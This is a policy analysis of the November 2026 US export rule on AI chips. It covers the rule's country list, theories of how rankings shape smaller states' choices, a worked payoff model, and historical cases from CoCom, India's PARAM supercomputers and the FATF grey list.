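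Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". BIS stops taking public comments on 19 January, so any change it makes in response may come too late for operators deciding whether to drop their Chinese customers. A separate clause gives certain shipments already on their way 30 days to arrive.

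| Buyer and use of the chips | Licence needed under the rule? |
|---|---|
| Malaysian company in Malaysia, local customers | Yes, because of the country |
| American company in Malaysia, local customers | No, but the shipper must report the sale |
| American company in Malaysia, renting 1,000 H100-equivalents to a Chinese AI developer | Yes, because of the customer |
| Polish company in Poland, local customers | No |
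| Polish company in Poland, renting 1,000 H100-equivalents to a Chinese AI developer | Yes, because of the customer |
| Chinese-owned company in Poland | Yes, because of the owner, as since 2023 |

BIS also tightened the rules for companies that design their own chips. A factory that makes an advanced processor must presume that it is a data-centre AI chip, subject to the controls, unless the designer can show otherwise by one of several routes. The November rule closes some of these routes to designers from countries that need licences for AI chips. A start-up in Singapore that wants a Taiwanese factory to make its processor will now find it harder to show that the processor is not a data-centre AI chip. Designing chips at home has therefore become a less convenient way for a listed country to avoid American conditions, because the best factories depend on American equipment.

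The rule formally repeals most of the 2025 framework, including its worldwide licence requirement and its control on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept one exception for chip manufacturing and also kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. BIS would therefore already have legal authority over the chips in any country it later adds to the list.

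### A shorter list with an open end

The 2025 framework imposed quotas or conditions on every country outside the top tier, while the November rule leaves most countries free to buy chips and restricts only those the US considers risky. India, Poland, Israel and Switzerland are better off than they would have been under the framework. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil were in the same middle tier in January 2025 but have now fallen behind those four.

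| | 2025 framework | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Countries ranked | All, in three tiers | The D groups and five named countries; the rest unrestricted unless they serve or sell to Chinese firms |
| Stated test | Measures against diversion, and an AI ecosystem that serves shared interests | Risk of diversion |
| Quantity | Country allocations, company quotas and percentage limits | No country quota; a threshold for computing power rented to Chinese firms |
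| Favoured companies | Those from the US and 18 allies | Those from the US |
| Way up | Security assurances could double the allocation; no route into the top tier | No published route off the list |
| Way down | A new rule, or loss of company status if a government withdrew its assurances | Designation by the Commerce Secretary, or penalties for tolerating evasion |

BIS called the five countries' risk of diversion "higher-than-normal" in its summary but "unacceptable" in its explanation. A risk could easily be higher than normal without being unacceptable, particularly for a trading hub like Singapore, which handles large volumes of goods. A government that wants its country taken off the list would need to know which of the two descriptions it has to disprove, and by what measure.

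The Commerce Secretary can add any other country after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, so Commerce can list a country without consulting the State Department, which would normally raise diplomatic concerns. BIS can also act against governments that "tolerate evasion". It mentions import restrictions, new licence requirements, bans on individual companies and "downgrading the country's status in the U.S. export control regime". Eighteen months earlier, BIS had criticised the framework for downgrading countries, which it now keeps available as a punishment.

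BIS can now add countries to the list if smugglers move to new centres, which partly addresses the Carnegie Endowment's warning that they would. This power also affects governments that are not on the list. Vietnam or the Philippines, for example, could attract data centre projects that would otherwise have gone to Malaysia, but if Chinese customers came with them, the risk of being listed would rise. That risk gives such countries a reason to check their chip imports before Washington asks them to.

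Because the test is based on conduct, a listed government has, in principle, more ways to improve its position than it had in the middle tier of 2025. It can inspect data centres, prosecute smugglers and share customs records, which is close to what the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had recommended for all countries, including allies. But BIS has not offered a reward for any of these measures. The only country it has promoted recently is the UAE, in July 2026, and it did so through a separate rule.

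Individual buyers face similar uncertainty because the rule gives Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wide discretion to decide which of them need more safeguards, as Wang (2026) noted in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* on the day the rule was released.

### Disputes over the list and the rule's authorship

BIS (2026) announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's advisory body on security. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". In the announcement, BIS named none of the five countries and referred only to data centres in third countries.

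The timing also gave people reason to doubt that diversion risk alone had decided the list. The administration released the rule as Trump set off to meet the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, noted that Trump often makes punitive moves on technology before such meetings. It also described a Commerce Department scrambling to look tough after reports that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. The five countries may still have a real diversion problem, but these motives make it harder to read the list as a ranking by risk, since a department under pressure to act would probably start with places already in the news. Singapore was in the news because, as Stan reported, US officials suspected a company there, Megaspeed, of passing on Nvidia chips.

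John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, supported the rule. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he welcomed the end of loopholes that China had used "for years". Nobody in that exchange discussed why the five countries were chosen over others.

Lawyers dispute BIS's description of the control on renting as a "logical extension" of the older licence requirement for chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad. Renting a chip is different from owning one, and for more than a decade BIS had told companies that its rules did not cover cloud computing. Morrison Foerster says that BIS now makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether past data centre deployments for Chinese customers were legal. If BIS is right, some operators in Southeast Asia may have broken the law before November without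 knowing it, which would weaken their governments' position in any talks about trust.

Singapore has disputed the label but has not criticised the rule. Its government called the country a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get round other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, raised his country's objections with Trump in person and said he would not accept limits on Chinese investment, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

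Nvidia reacted before BIS could decide on licences. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), the Financial Times reported on 26 November that the company had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. The report did not mention Brazil, the fifth country on the list. Singapore's deputy prime minister said on 27 November that his government had not confirmed the halt. A licence requirement allows sales to continue with permission, but a cautious seller may stop selling while it is unsure how BIS will decide.

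On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs and the official behind Pax Silica, praised Singapore's cooperation with the new rule. "We want Singapore to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres," he said, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026). Two weeks earlier BIS had put Singapore among five countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Singapore's ministries were by then asking Washington how Singaporean companies could get "trusted access". The prime minister had offered to help US officials check how chips were being used, though he said it was not Singapore's job to enforce other countries' export controls.

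## Theory of how a ranking changes a country's choices

Washington's mixed signals to Singapore suggest that American officials have several goals for chip exports, and a country's best response to its rank depends on which goal it expects to prevail.

### Three aims for AI exports

Winter-Levy sorted the American debate into three strategies and admitted that the groupings were crude. Supporters of one of these strategies, control, want to keep the most advanced AI within a small group of allies. They tend to expect dramatic advances within a few years, which would make even a short lead valuable. They also worry that a government hosting an American data centre could steal the models inside it or seize the building, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956.

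Supporters of diffusion want American chips and software in as many markets as possible before Chinese rivals arrive. Many of them expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and doubt that export controls can hold back a technology with so many uses. They argue that Britain's attempt to keep its textile machinery to itself during the Industrial Revolution mainly shrank the market for British firms.

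Supporters of using chips as leverage would trade access to them for concessions. Lennart Heim of RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI would limit the demands to AI, for example by asking buyers to report AI incidents and protect their models from theft. Others would ask for votes at the United Nations, military access or better trade terms.

A ranked country's chances of reward or punishment depend on which strategy the United States follows. If control prevails, nothing the country does is likely to get it into the top tier. If diffusion prevails, the United States wants to sell the chips and will probably not carry out a threat to withhold them. Only leverage needs both a believable reward and a believable penalty. Indonesia's government, for example, cannot tell which strategy will prevail, since supporters of each have worked on the same policy. The Carnegie Endowment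 described the 2025 framework as a compromise among the three aims, which may be why the middle tier got generous supplies but no stated way to reach the top tier.

Leverage also depends on judging the other side's alternatives correctly. Winter-Levy warned that Washington will give its chips away for minor concessions if it undervalues them, and will lose the deal and perhaps the market if it overvalues them. Delay also hurts Washington. Emirati sources said that China cited the slow licensing of the Microsoft deal with G42 as evidence that the United States was arrogant and unreliable. An industry source feared that published chip quotas would offend countries by becoming a "trustometer", a public measure of how much Washington trusted each one.

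### What gives a threat its force

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) offers a general explanation for why the United States can make such threats. Economic networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect), provided it has laws and agencies that let it use that authority. The United States and its allies could do both in financial messaging, the system banks use to arrange transfers. On the internet, the United States could watch but had no institutions for shutting other states out.

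AI chips fit the chokepoint half of this theory well. The foreign direct product rule gives the United States authority over chips made in Taiwan, and BIS has the powers to use it, though not always enough staff. Monitoring is harder, because a chip sends no messages through an American hub after it leaves the factory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls assume someone can verify who uses a chip after the sale but provide no way to do so. The customer lists and sales reports that BIS has demanded since 2025 partly substitute for this.

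Farrell and Newman exclude ordinary commodities with many suppliers from their argument, so by their reasoning American power would shrink if China became a serious second source of AI chips. Other scholars, including Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, expect a hub's power to shrink in most networks as new hubs appear and dependence becomes mutual. Farrell and Newman reply that an established hub can last a long time because a challenger has to persuade many users to move at once.

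Some middle-sized states have hubs of their own. South Korea, a top-tier ally under the 2025 framework, sent more than half of its semiconductor exports to China in 2024. According to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), South Korea responded to American controls by securing temporary, conditional exemptions, which gave its companies time to plan large investments. The paper argues that such delays also make Korea harder to coerce. Most countries in the middle tier make nothing that both great powers need as much as they need Korean chips.

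A threat's effect also depends on who makes it. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner, 1999) compares Iraq with Israel. Iraq gave up no Kuwaiti territory under sanctions that cost it about half its national product, while Israel froze new settlements in 1992 to obtain $10 billion in American loan guarantees. Drezner argues that a government weighs future disputes as well as present losses. If it expects many conflicts with the country applying the pressure, it fears that a concession now will weaken it in the next one. An ally expects fewer conflicts, so it has less to lose by conceding. The country applying the pressure, however, coerces rivals readily and hesitates with friends unless coercion would hurt the friend far more than itself.

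By this reasoning, withholding the same number of chips should win Washington more concessions from Poland than from Malaysia. But Drezner defines coercion as a threat tied to "an articulated political demand", and BIS has published no demand that a country could meet to get off the November list. A listed government therefore has no published demand to concede to, though it can ask Washington what it wants.

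Drezner (2003) argued in a later article, *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, that most successful coercion can be expected to end before sanctions begin. A target that would rather concede than face sanctions has a reason to concede as soon as it believes the threat. Counting only sanctions that took effect would therefore make coercion look less effective than it is. The same bias could affect judgements about chip rules, because a government that changed its conduct to avoid being listed would not appear among the listed countries.

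### Why smaller states hedge

Most states caught between two great powers avoid choosing a side. Kuik (2026), in *Theorizing Hedging*, calls hedging the usual behaviour of states that are not great powers when they are uncertain, and compares it to how farmers and fund managers handle risk. According to UKM's *New Publication*, a notice from Kuik's university in Malaysia, whether a state hedges depends largely on how sure it is of its main threats and of its main allies' support. Domestic politics then shapes how it hedges. A chip rule that officials can change or extend at short notice makes American support less certain, so it should encourage hedging.

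Countries can hedge openly over AI chips. Malaysia's former trade minister said that neutrality included access to chips from both Nvidia and Huawei, according to Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026). Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* lists hedging as one of four approaches, alongside aligning with a superpower, specialising in one part of the supply chain and sharing sovereignty with other countries to gain influence.

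Hedging can also fail. Korolev, in *When Hedging Fails*, judges a hedging state by whether it stays secure and keeps its freedom to decide. Success depends on how uncertain the contest between the great powers still is, whether the state has protection to fall back on, and how prudently its leaders read the situation. As rivalry hardens, fallback protection matters more and mistakes do more harm. Korolev finds that Georgia and Ukraine failed to hedge between Russia and the West, while Malaysia, Vietnam and the Philippines have so far managed it between China and the United States. Korolev presents these five selected cases as a check on whether the theory is plausible. The failures also involved territory and war, whereas a government that misjudges chip policy risks only empty data centres.

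### A worked example

A small model shows when a hedging country would do better to align. The numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters. Over some period, middle-tier access to American chips is worth 6 to a country and top-tier access 12. Its ties with China, such as investment and customers, are worth 3. Safeguards that would satisfy Washington, such as customs inspections and checks on data centres, cost 1.

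If the country aligns, it gives up the Chinese ties and pays for the safeguards, which leaves 6 − 1 = 5. With probability p, Washington promotes it to the top tier, which adds 6, so aligning is worth 5 + 6p on average. If it stays hedged, it has 6 + 3 = 9, but with probability r it loses all its American access, so hedging is worth 9 − 6r on average.

A country does better by aligning when 5 + 6p is greater than 9 − 6r, which simplifies to p + r > 2/3. A country that aligns gives up 4 through lost ties and the safeguards, so the hope of promotion (6p) and the fear of losing access (6r) must together be worth more than 4.

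| Situation | p | r | Aligning | Hedging | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No route upward, moderate risk | 0 | 1/3 | 5 | 7 | Hedge |
| No route upward, severe risk | 0 | 5/6 | 5 | 4 | Align |
| Some hope, moderate risk | 1/3 | 1/3 | 7 | 7 | Indifferent |
| Good hope, moderate risk | 2/3 | 1/3 | 9 | 7 | Align |

When a country cannot move up the ranking, as in the 2025 framework, only the threat of losing access can lead it to align. It aligns only if it thinks the chance of losing access is above two thirds. A one-in-three chance of promotion halves that threshold to one third. Of the ways Washington could win more alignment, making promotion believable may therefore require the smallest concessions, since Washington would give up little until a country qualified.

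Here p is the government's own estimate of its chance of promotion. The Carnegie Endowment recommended a deliberately vague offer of promotion, which in the model lowers p unless other countries' experience makes up for the vagueness. The UAE's promotion in July 2026 might raise p for a country with similar money and energy to offer, but do little for Thailand.

The same ranking can also have opposite effects on different countries. A country whose Chinese ties are worth only 0.5 loses 1.5 by aligning, and is better off aligning once p + r exceeds a quarter. A country whose ties are worth 6 loses 7 by aligning, and no threat alone can justify that, because it would lose only 6 even if it were certain to lose access.

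### A rule that may not last

Governments have reason to doubt that any particular rule will last. BIS abandoned the 2025 framework after four months. Access to AI models has changed even faster. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a US letter required one company to get a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners from this requirement for the more specialised model, and foreign customers regained access to the more widely used one on 1 July.

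Suppose the country expects the rule to lapse halfway through the period, after which it will have the same access whatever it chose. Promotion and loss of access now matter for half as long, so each is worth at most 3. If the country has sold its Chinese holdings and cannot buy them back, it still loses 4 by aligning. Aligning is then worth 5 + 3p and hedging 9 − 3r, so aligning is better only when p + r exceeds four thirds. That is impossible if the country has no chance of promotion. Even if it were certain to lose access for the life of the rule by hedging, hedging would be worth 6 and aligning 5.

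If the country could resume its Chinese ties and stop paying for safeguards as soon as the rule lapsed, the cost would also halve and the threshold would return to two thirds. A government that doubts the rule will last should therefore prefer steps it can reverse. It might hire more customs inspectors and promise to review its Chinese contracts, but put off selling any shares in Chinese companies.

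### Rival suppliers

China also competes for the country, though the example treats it as a fixed source of benefits. The formal model closest to the chip case is in *The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), where two rival powers sell technology to the rest of the world. Allied countries can use only one power's technology, while "boundary" countries use both. Each power threatens to cut off a boundary country unless the country gives it money or political concessions and buys less from the rival.

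Each power can demand as much as the country would lose by refusing, so the country's welfare equals what it would have without the United States, plus what it would have without China, minus what it has with both. Leaving aside the taxes and subsidies that the powers also demand, in the worked example this is 3 + 6 − 9 = 0. The country keeps nothing because neither supplier can replace any of what the other provides. If each power's technology could partly replace the other's, the country might have 5 without the United States and 7 without China, and so keep 5 + 7 − 9 = 3. Rivalry therefore helps a middle power only if the rivals' products are substitutes. Sales data are needed to judge how far Chinese chips can replace American ones.

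A partial substitute also weakens the American threat in the worked example. If Chinese chips could restore 3 of the 6 lost with American access, hedging would be worth 9 − 3r, which never falls below 6, and a country with no route upward would never align. But Clayton and colleagues fix each country's type by geography or similar constraints, so no boundary country can become an ally, and their model can't be used to study how the hope of promotion affects a country's choices.

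In a second model, from *Bystander on the Fence* (Morgan and Xia, 2026), a sanctioning power and its target both make offers to a "bystander", which can side with either or stay independent. Morgan and Xia fitted the model to Russian oil, treating India and China together as the bystander. Of the outcomes they modelled, cooperation among India, China and Russia matched the trade data best. They estimate that the sanctions could have been roughly 70 per cent more effective if India and China had acted independently or if the sanctioning countries had made them a better offer.

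In the oil model, the sanctioning side raises its bids to make Russia pay more for the bystander's support, but never bids enough to win. Washington might likewise prefer to let China spend heavily on data centres in Malaysia. The comparison is imperfect because Russia was selling the sanctioned good, whereas the United States is the one selling the chips. China offers middle powers its own chips, investment and rent from Chinese AI companies.

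Washington can also threaten a country with more than the loss of chips. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) traces a dominant country's power to its ability to combine threats across unrelated parts of an economic relationship. If Washington threatened a tariff worth 2 on top of the loss of chips, hedging in the worked example would be worth 9 − 8r, and a country with no way to move up the ranking would align once r passed one half.

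There is reason to be careful with all such models, because Morgan and Kobayashi tested predictions from an earlier bargaining model of sanctions and found no support for them. The two sides seemed to pay little attention to each other, at least in the way the theory required.

### Building at home, and smuggling

Building chips at home costs money for years before it replaces any imports, so it offers little protection against a threat that may be carried out next year. But it can improve a country's bargaining position before it produces much. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, find that a dominant country's power rises disproportionately as it approaches control of the whole supply of an input, so at that point a small alternative source can reduce its power considerably. They also warn that countries which cut their dependence without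 coordinating fragment the world economy inefficiently. A chip programme that relies on American equipment improves a country's bargaining position less, because Washington can restrict the equipment too.

Diversion does not fit a model in which a country makes one choice, because the smuggler takes the profit while everyone else in the country bears the risk of losing access. *The Economics of Compute Export Controls* stresses that the incentive to get round a trade barrier grows with the price gap it creates. Tighter limits on China should therefore make smuggling through Malaysia or Thailand more profitable, even if their governments change nothing. Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War* separates the strategic choice between American and Chinese suppliers from policing diversion at home, and a government can act on one without the other.

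Suppose the country in the worked example keeps its Chinese ties but pays for the safeguards, and that this cuts its risk of losing access from one half to one sixth. Hedging is then worth 8 − 1 = 7 with safeguards, compared with 6 without them. Aligning is worth more than 7 only if p exceeds one third. Good customs work may therefore let a country hedge more safely, so an increase in inspections does not show that it has taken America's side.

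### When the bottom rank also gets chips

China was in the bottom tier of the 2025 framework, but since January 2026 it has been able to apply for H200s with some hope of approval. If a demoted country could still expect chips worth 2, demotion would reduce its payoff by 4 instead of 6, and hedging would be worth 9 − 4r. A country that could not move up would then never gain by aligning, because hedging would be worth 5, the same as aligning, even if demotion were certain.

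Selling American chips to China may also improve what China can offer other countries. In the model of *The Great Game*, the chips make Chinese technology better and cheaper, so a boundary country has a better alternative and can resist American demands more easily. Legal sales may also lower the risk that countries on the smuggling routes are listed, because Chinese companies that can buy H200s legally have less reason to pay a premium for smuggled ones.

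### Three rival predictions

These arguments support different expectations about a ranking's effects. A ranking should pull countries towards alignment with the United States where promotion seems likely, the threat is credible and ties with China are worth little. It should push them towards China where they cannot move up and China can supply a substitute. It should mostly lead to negotiation where the terms are unclear or officials can change them.

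| Prediction | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Ranked countries give up Chinese investments or equipment more than similar unranked ones do, and the changes last | They keep their Chinese ties, or made the same changes before the ranking |
| Turn to China | Ranked countries install more Chinese AI chips in place of American ones than similar unranked countries do | Threats to buy from Huawei with no chips installed, or Chinese projects that began before the ranking |
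| Negotiation | Access departs from the published rule, and the terms vary with what each government can offer | Officials apply the published rule alike to countries with much to offer and countries with little |

The first and third predictions are easy to confuse, because a negotiation can end with a country giving up its Chinese ties. Comparing countries that behave alike but have different amounts to offer can help separate them. If a poor country that polices its chip imports well receives the same terms as a rich one, the terms reward conduct. If the rich one gets better terms after promising to invest in American data centres, bargaining power probably explains the difference. What a country gave up also helps separate the predictions, because selling a stake in a Chinese AI company is hard to undo, whereas a government can drop a promise to consult Washington as soon as the rule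 changes.

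## Historical evidence from earlier regimes that ranked countries

US chip rankings are too recent to show whether a believable offer of a higher rank changes what a government does. During the Cold War, Western governments ranked countries for more than forty years, and some countries moved up.

### CoCom and the neutral countries

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc and, soon afterwards, China. By 1990 its 17 members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. They decided by consensus which goods to control and which countries to restrict, so any member could block a change.

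Countries in neither camp were a weak point in the controls, because a company in Austria or Singapore could buy controlled equipment and resell it to Moscow. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), an American study of export controls, lists five things CoCom asked these countries to do: issue import certificates and confirm deliveries; control re-exports of goods from CoCom members; control their own exports of similar goods; cooperate with checks before licensing and after shipment; and help with enforcement, including in free-trade zones.

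Section 5(k) of the US Export Administration Act required the government to give cooperating countries licensing treatment similar to that of CoCom members. Officials used the nine available benefits as bargaining tools and granted them in stages as a country put its export controls in place.

| Country | First benefit | Benefits by late 1990, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | June 1986 | 8 |
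| Sweden | July 1987 | 3 |
| Finland | August 1987 | 8 |
| Singapore | October 1987 | 2 |
| Austria | December 1987 | 4 |

Singapore, which BIS put on its list of risky destinations in November 2026, received the least benefit. One of its two benefits was a general licence that a 1988 law had made almost redundant. The other let American companies ship controlled goods to Singapore's government agencies without individual licences. South Korea signed a memorandum with Washington in 1987, but its parliament did not ratify it until 1989, and its first benefits were not due until late 1990.

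Governments accepted published conditions and received graded rewards, which looks like evidence for alignment, but the rewards were modest. The National Academies thought only four kinds of benefit had significant value. They also found that CoCom as a whole offered no economic reward for cooperating and no real penalty for refusing, because most members other than the United States rarely restricted sales to countries outside the Soviet bloc and China. Sweden and Switzerland had cooperated with CoCom informally for years, so the benefits may partly have rewarded what they were already doing.

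The same act also told the president to certify countries whose export controls met a legal standard, after which the government could control very few exports to them. This was Washington's best offer, but by the time of the study no president had certified any country, not even a CoCom member.

The United States was the only CoCom member that required its permission for re-exports from friendly countries. Some foreign companies avoided this requirement by designing American parts out of their products, a practice that the National Academies call "de-Americanization". Nvidia and Oracle predicted that the 2025 framework would have a similar effect. However, a Swedish manufacturer in 1988 could often find a German or Japanese part that did the same job, whereas a data centre operator in 2026 can turn only to China for an alternative.

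CoCom sometimes eased limits on a country for reasons other than good conduct. In 1985, at American urging, it relaxed its limits on sales to China but not to the Soviet Union, because the United States wanted to help China modernise. The new limit became known as the "China Green Line". In January 2026, the United States similarly decided to consider H200 sales to China. In both cases, it improved the terms for a country near the bottom of the ranking without first asking that country to adopt export controls.

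### How Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia left the restricted list

After communist rule collapsed in Central Europe, CoCom still restricted countries that no longer belonged to a hostile bloc. The White House proposed treating those that adopted approved safeguards as "in transition" to unrestricted status. In May 1990 CoCom told Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia that it would lift its restrictions once they had working export controls. Each needed a legal basis for the controls, an office to run them, a register of trading companies and a permit review for each transaction.

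Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia received better terms before they had finished meeting CoCom's conditions. Tech Monitor reported that companies could now apply to sell Eastern Europe computers with a processing data rate of up to 1,000 million bits a second. The three countries, which had agreed to prevent re-exports, would get favourable consideration for machines twice as fast. CoCom was in effect setting different limits on computing power for different tiers of countries, as BIS would do 35 years later, but it published a way to leave the lower tier.

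Hungary left CoCom's list on 1 May 1992. It was the first country to do so, according to the White House press secretary, Fitzwater (1992), in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Relaxation of Restrictions on Exports*. He added that American officials had worked closely with Hungary to design its safeguards. That December, a British minister said CoCom would consider removing other countries as they made progress on effective controls, according to Hansard (1992), the record of the UK Parliament.

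By then CoCom had made much the same offer to Russia and Ukraine. In *CoCom and the Future of Conventional Arms Exports*, written at the end of 1993, two US Army captains, Hove and von Tersch (1993), asked why only Hungary had accepted. They reasoned that because outside pressure on each country had been about equal, the difference had to come from domestic social, political and economic conditions, which sanctions could do little to change.

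Their comparison soon went out of date. The Polish government had begun work on a control law in December 1991, and parliament passed it in December 1993, the month of the thesis. The law took effect on 25 March 1994, and CoCom removed Poland the same day. The Czech Republic and Slovakia, by then separate countries, passed re-export laws and also came off the list shortly before CoCom dissolved on 31 March. Russia and Ukraine were still in a restricted American country group that May. Domestic conditions seem to have determined how fast the Central European countries moved, but all of them accepted the offer.

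It is harder to say how much the offer itself mattered, because all of these governments wanted to join Western institutions and might have adopted export controls anyway. They also had little left to gain by the time they finished the work. Tech Monitor reported that a US embassy official in the Czech Republic doubted removal would make much difference to the wider economy. The head of a local computer company expected only less paperwork, though he called removal "a very visible political signal". That suggests status was part of the attraction, which fits BIS's later admission that "second-tier" labels had hurt relations with dozens of countries.

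Their American rank improved more slowly. In May 1994 the Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS) moved Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia to a better country group (*Export Administration Regulations*, 1994). But a Federal Register rule shows that until 2005 American exporters still needed a licence to send these countries one class of controlled goods, although NATO's older members were exempt. By then Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had been in NATO for six years. The 2005 rule lifted the requirement for eleven countries, all of which were in the middle tier of the framework twenty years later.

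The Central European case is the best historical evidence that a published way to move up the ranking can get governments to build export controls. It is weaker evidence for Malaysia or Thailand, because neither is trying to join a Western alliance and both earn money from Chinese customers, whereas Poland in 1990 was trying to leave the Soviet bloc. CoCom also decided by consensus, so no single minister could put a country back under restrictions, as the US Commerce Secretary can now.

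Hungary took two years to get off the list and Poland nearly four. If a new chip generation arrives every year, as BIS assumes, a country that waited as long as Poland would fall almost four generations behind. CoCom also loosened its controls while Poland waited. The White House noted that computers had become so widespread that most US computer exports no longer needed controls. BIS, by contrast, has kept its main threshold for AI chips at 4,800 TPP since 2023, so more chips fall under the controls as they improve, and a low rank restricts a country more each year.

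### India's Cray and the PARAM machines

In the mid-1980s India wanted to buy a Cray X-MP/24, an American supercomputer with two processors, to forecast the monsoon. US officials feared that India might use it to design nuclear weapons or missiles, or that the technology might reach the Soviet Union. In 1987 they approved only the single-processor X-MP/14, which went to a weather centre in New Delhi. The Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore also wanted a Cray but never got one.

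The National Academies briefly describe the Supercomputer Safeguard Plan, under which the United States restricted access to supercomputers installed anywhere except in the United States, Canada and Japan. These three countries formed a much smaller top tier than the one BIS drew up in 2025.

In 1988 the Indian government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing in Pune and gave it three years to build a machine that could perform a billion calculations a second. The centre unveiled the PARAM 8000 in 1991. It split each problem among as many as 256 cheap processors, called transputers, from the British company Inmos, whereas Cray's machines relied on a few very fast processors.

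Many Indian accounts treat PARAM as a direct response to American denial, and the timing supports them. But India's National Aerospace Laboratories had already built a parallel computer, Flosolver, in 1986, before Washington approved the smaller Cray, and engineers around the world were learning to combine cheap processors at that time. Denial probably explains why the state paid for a large national programme with a short deadline, but it does not explain why Indian engineers were interested in parallel computing. India might well have built something similar even if it had received a Cray X-MP/24.

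The centre supplied PARAM machines to Indian universities and laboratories and exported a few, including to Russia, but it never became a large commercial supplier. Its later machines used processors from American companies such as Sun and IBM. The PARAM Siddhi-AI of 2020 ran on Nvidia A100s, which BIS put under export controls two years later. India had learned to design and run large computers, but it still bought the processors abroad.

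That makes PARAM a poor guide to what a country could do if it lost access to AI chips. In 1988 the United States withheld a finished machine, and India could build a substitute from parts sold on the open market. BIS now controls the processor itself, so India's present chip programme faces a harder problem. A country could still link many chips that fall below the threshold, but it would need more chips and electricity to do the same work.

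### The money-laundering grey list

None of these cases measures how much a low rank harms a country. The best-studied list for that question comes from finance. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created, sets standards against money laundering and publishes two lists of countries that fall short. The black list names countries that do not cooperate. The grey list names countries that have promised to fix their weaknesses, and it imposes no formal restrictions.

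Any harm from grey-listing must therefore come from private decisions. Morse argued in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that banks and investors take the list as a sign of risk and pull back, which pushes governments to comply. Kida and Paetzold tried to measure the effect in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper.

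They used quarterly data for 2000 to 2017. Their main regression covered 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which had been on the grey list, and in simplified form it was

capital inflow = β₀ × listed + controls + error,

where *listed* equals 1 around the time FATF names a country and 0 otherwise, and inflow is a share of GDP. The coefficient β₀ is the effect of listing. The difficulty is choosing the controls, since interest rates, commodity prices, credit ratings and much else also move capital.

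Kida and Paetzold used lasso, a statistical method that discards variables adding little to a prediction, to choose controls from 2,842 candidate variables. They ran it once to find variables that predicted capital inflows and again to find those that predicted grey-listing. They then estimated β₀, the effect of grey-listing on capital inflows, in an ordinary regression that controlled for every variable either run had kept. This reduces the risk of attributing a fall in inflows to grey-listing when something else caused it.

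Capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP when a country was listed, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.6 to 10.5 per cent. For a country that produces $10 billion a quarter, that is $760 million less each quarter. The estimate covers three quarters on each side of the announcement. It drops to 4.8 per cent with one quarter on each side and rises to 8.2 per cent with four. Listings made up only about 0.7 per cent of the observations, so the result is based on few events.

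Later work points to a smaller effect. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, added data on bank transactions and found that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP in a sample of 86 countries, at most about a third of the IMF figure. Countries that came off the list recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of what they had lost, probably because banks that have cut ties find them expensive to rebuild. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, doubted that the market mechanism explains FATF's influence. Banks can buy detailed information about individual clients, so they may have little use for a label on a whole country.

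Most countries that FATF lists change their laws. By October 2024 it had publicly identified 112 countries and territories, and 85 of them, about three quarters, had made the required reforms and left the process, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page from SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence agency. But FATF itself judges the reforms, and nobody knows how many of those countries would have made them without being listed. Lagarda and Verastegui cite research arguing that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance.

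If Case-Ruchala and Nance are right, governments may reform because they expect to lose money, whether or not they actually would. Fear of a chip ranking could influence governments in the same way. India's and Poland's complaints about the 2025 limits would then be useful evidence, even though the limits were not enforced.

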